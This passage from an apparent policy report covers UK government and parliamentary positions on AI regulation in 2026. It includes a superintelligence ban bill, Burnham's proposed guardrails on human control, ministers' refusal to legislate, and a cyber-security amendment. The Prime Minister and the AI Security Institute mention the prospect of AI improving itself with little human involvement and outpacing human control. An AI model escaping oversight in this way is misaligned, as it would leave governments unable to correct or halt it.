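Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in the summer of 2026, but the government's position in the Lords did not change at first. On 16 July a minister said that the government would "legislate where we need to" and gave the Online Safety Act as an example, according to Hansard. Lord Holmes argued that a sector-by-sector approach would leave gaps in accountability. The minister said the government would always look for such gaps and act if necessary. Another peer asked whether the new Prime Minister knew of this approach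 and supported it, but the reply was about regulators' funding and workload.

Later that month, peers asked an urgent question about the new government's decision to disband DSIT, Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, moved to the Cabinet Office. Viscount Camrose had preferred the central function, which was supposed to sit in DSIT, over a statutory authority. The department's closure shows the weakness of that choice, because an authority created by Parliament would have survived the reorganisation.

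In September the government rejected a much more drastic bill than Lord Holmes's, saying it was not the right approach. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham in support, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

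However, ministers avoided ruling out new laws altogether. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and science, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later Lord Wood of Anfield answered a question about superintelligence for the Foreign Office, again saying that existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Hansard).

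Burnham sounded far more worried when he gave evidence on 30 November to the Commons Liaison Committee, which questions the Prime Minister. He told MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wanted countries to agree on four guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) summarised these as human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for good. The UK would seek agreement on them as a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

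According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. But he presented the guardrails as the start of an international conversation and did not announce a UK law to enforce them.

The AI Security Institute had written to him the day before. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes its leaders as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They added that clear proof of AI rapidly improving itself might arrive only once the process was under way. If the institute is right, a government that waits until it understands the risks well may act too late, which is a serious problem for the argument Viscount Camrose made in 2024.

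In the most recent answer, on 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected both a new law on frontier AI and a legal duty to test models independently before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He mainly feared that the UK would lose access to the best models if it legislated. He also said that removing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

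Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister, had held back because the risks were not well enough understood. Reynolds was concerned that American companies might keep their models out of the UK, which better knowledge of the risks would not prevent. Officials also feared that creating a new regulator could lead these companies to stop voluntarily giving the AI Security Institute early access to their models.

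Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The EU has a comprehensive AI law and the UK does not, so the four-point difference gives a rough idea of how much access the UK might lose under such a law. The difference is fairly small, but companies would give up less revenue by leaving the UK than by leaving the EU, so they might be more willing to leave. Byrne rejected Reynolds's argument and said Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

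### What the government has done

Ministers have taken more practical action on cyberattacks than on AI in general. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement on 12 October 2026, Narayan (2026) said that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to manage the risks they create. He announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The autumn Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

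On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services such as energy and health. The amendment is the nearest thing to a law on AI developers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow.

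Smith, who opposes the amendment, thinks it goes much further. On her reading, if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, even if the developer was based abroad. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it if it refused. Much of this will depend on the eventual regulations. But if she is even partly right, the government was asking Parliament for a power to require testing less than two months before Reynolds said that compulsory testing before release would be counter-productive. The two positions are compatible only if ministers mean to use the power narrowly, for cyber risks to essential services.

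The bill had not become law by 30 November. On 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the UK's protection against AI risks, including that the government has no legal right to examine a model, that developers have no duty to report incidents, and that there is no power to halt a dangerous system. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but noted that it is not a regulator. It recommended a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, which is more than Lord Holmes's Bill would require.
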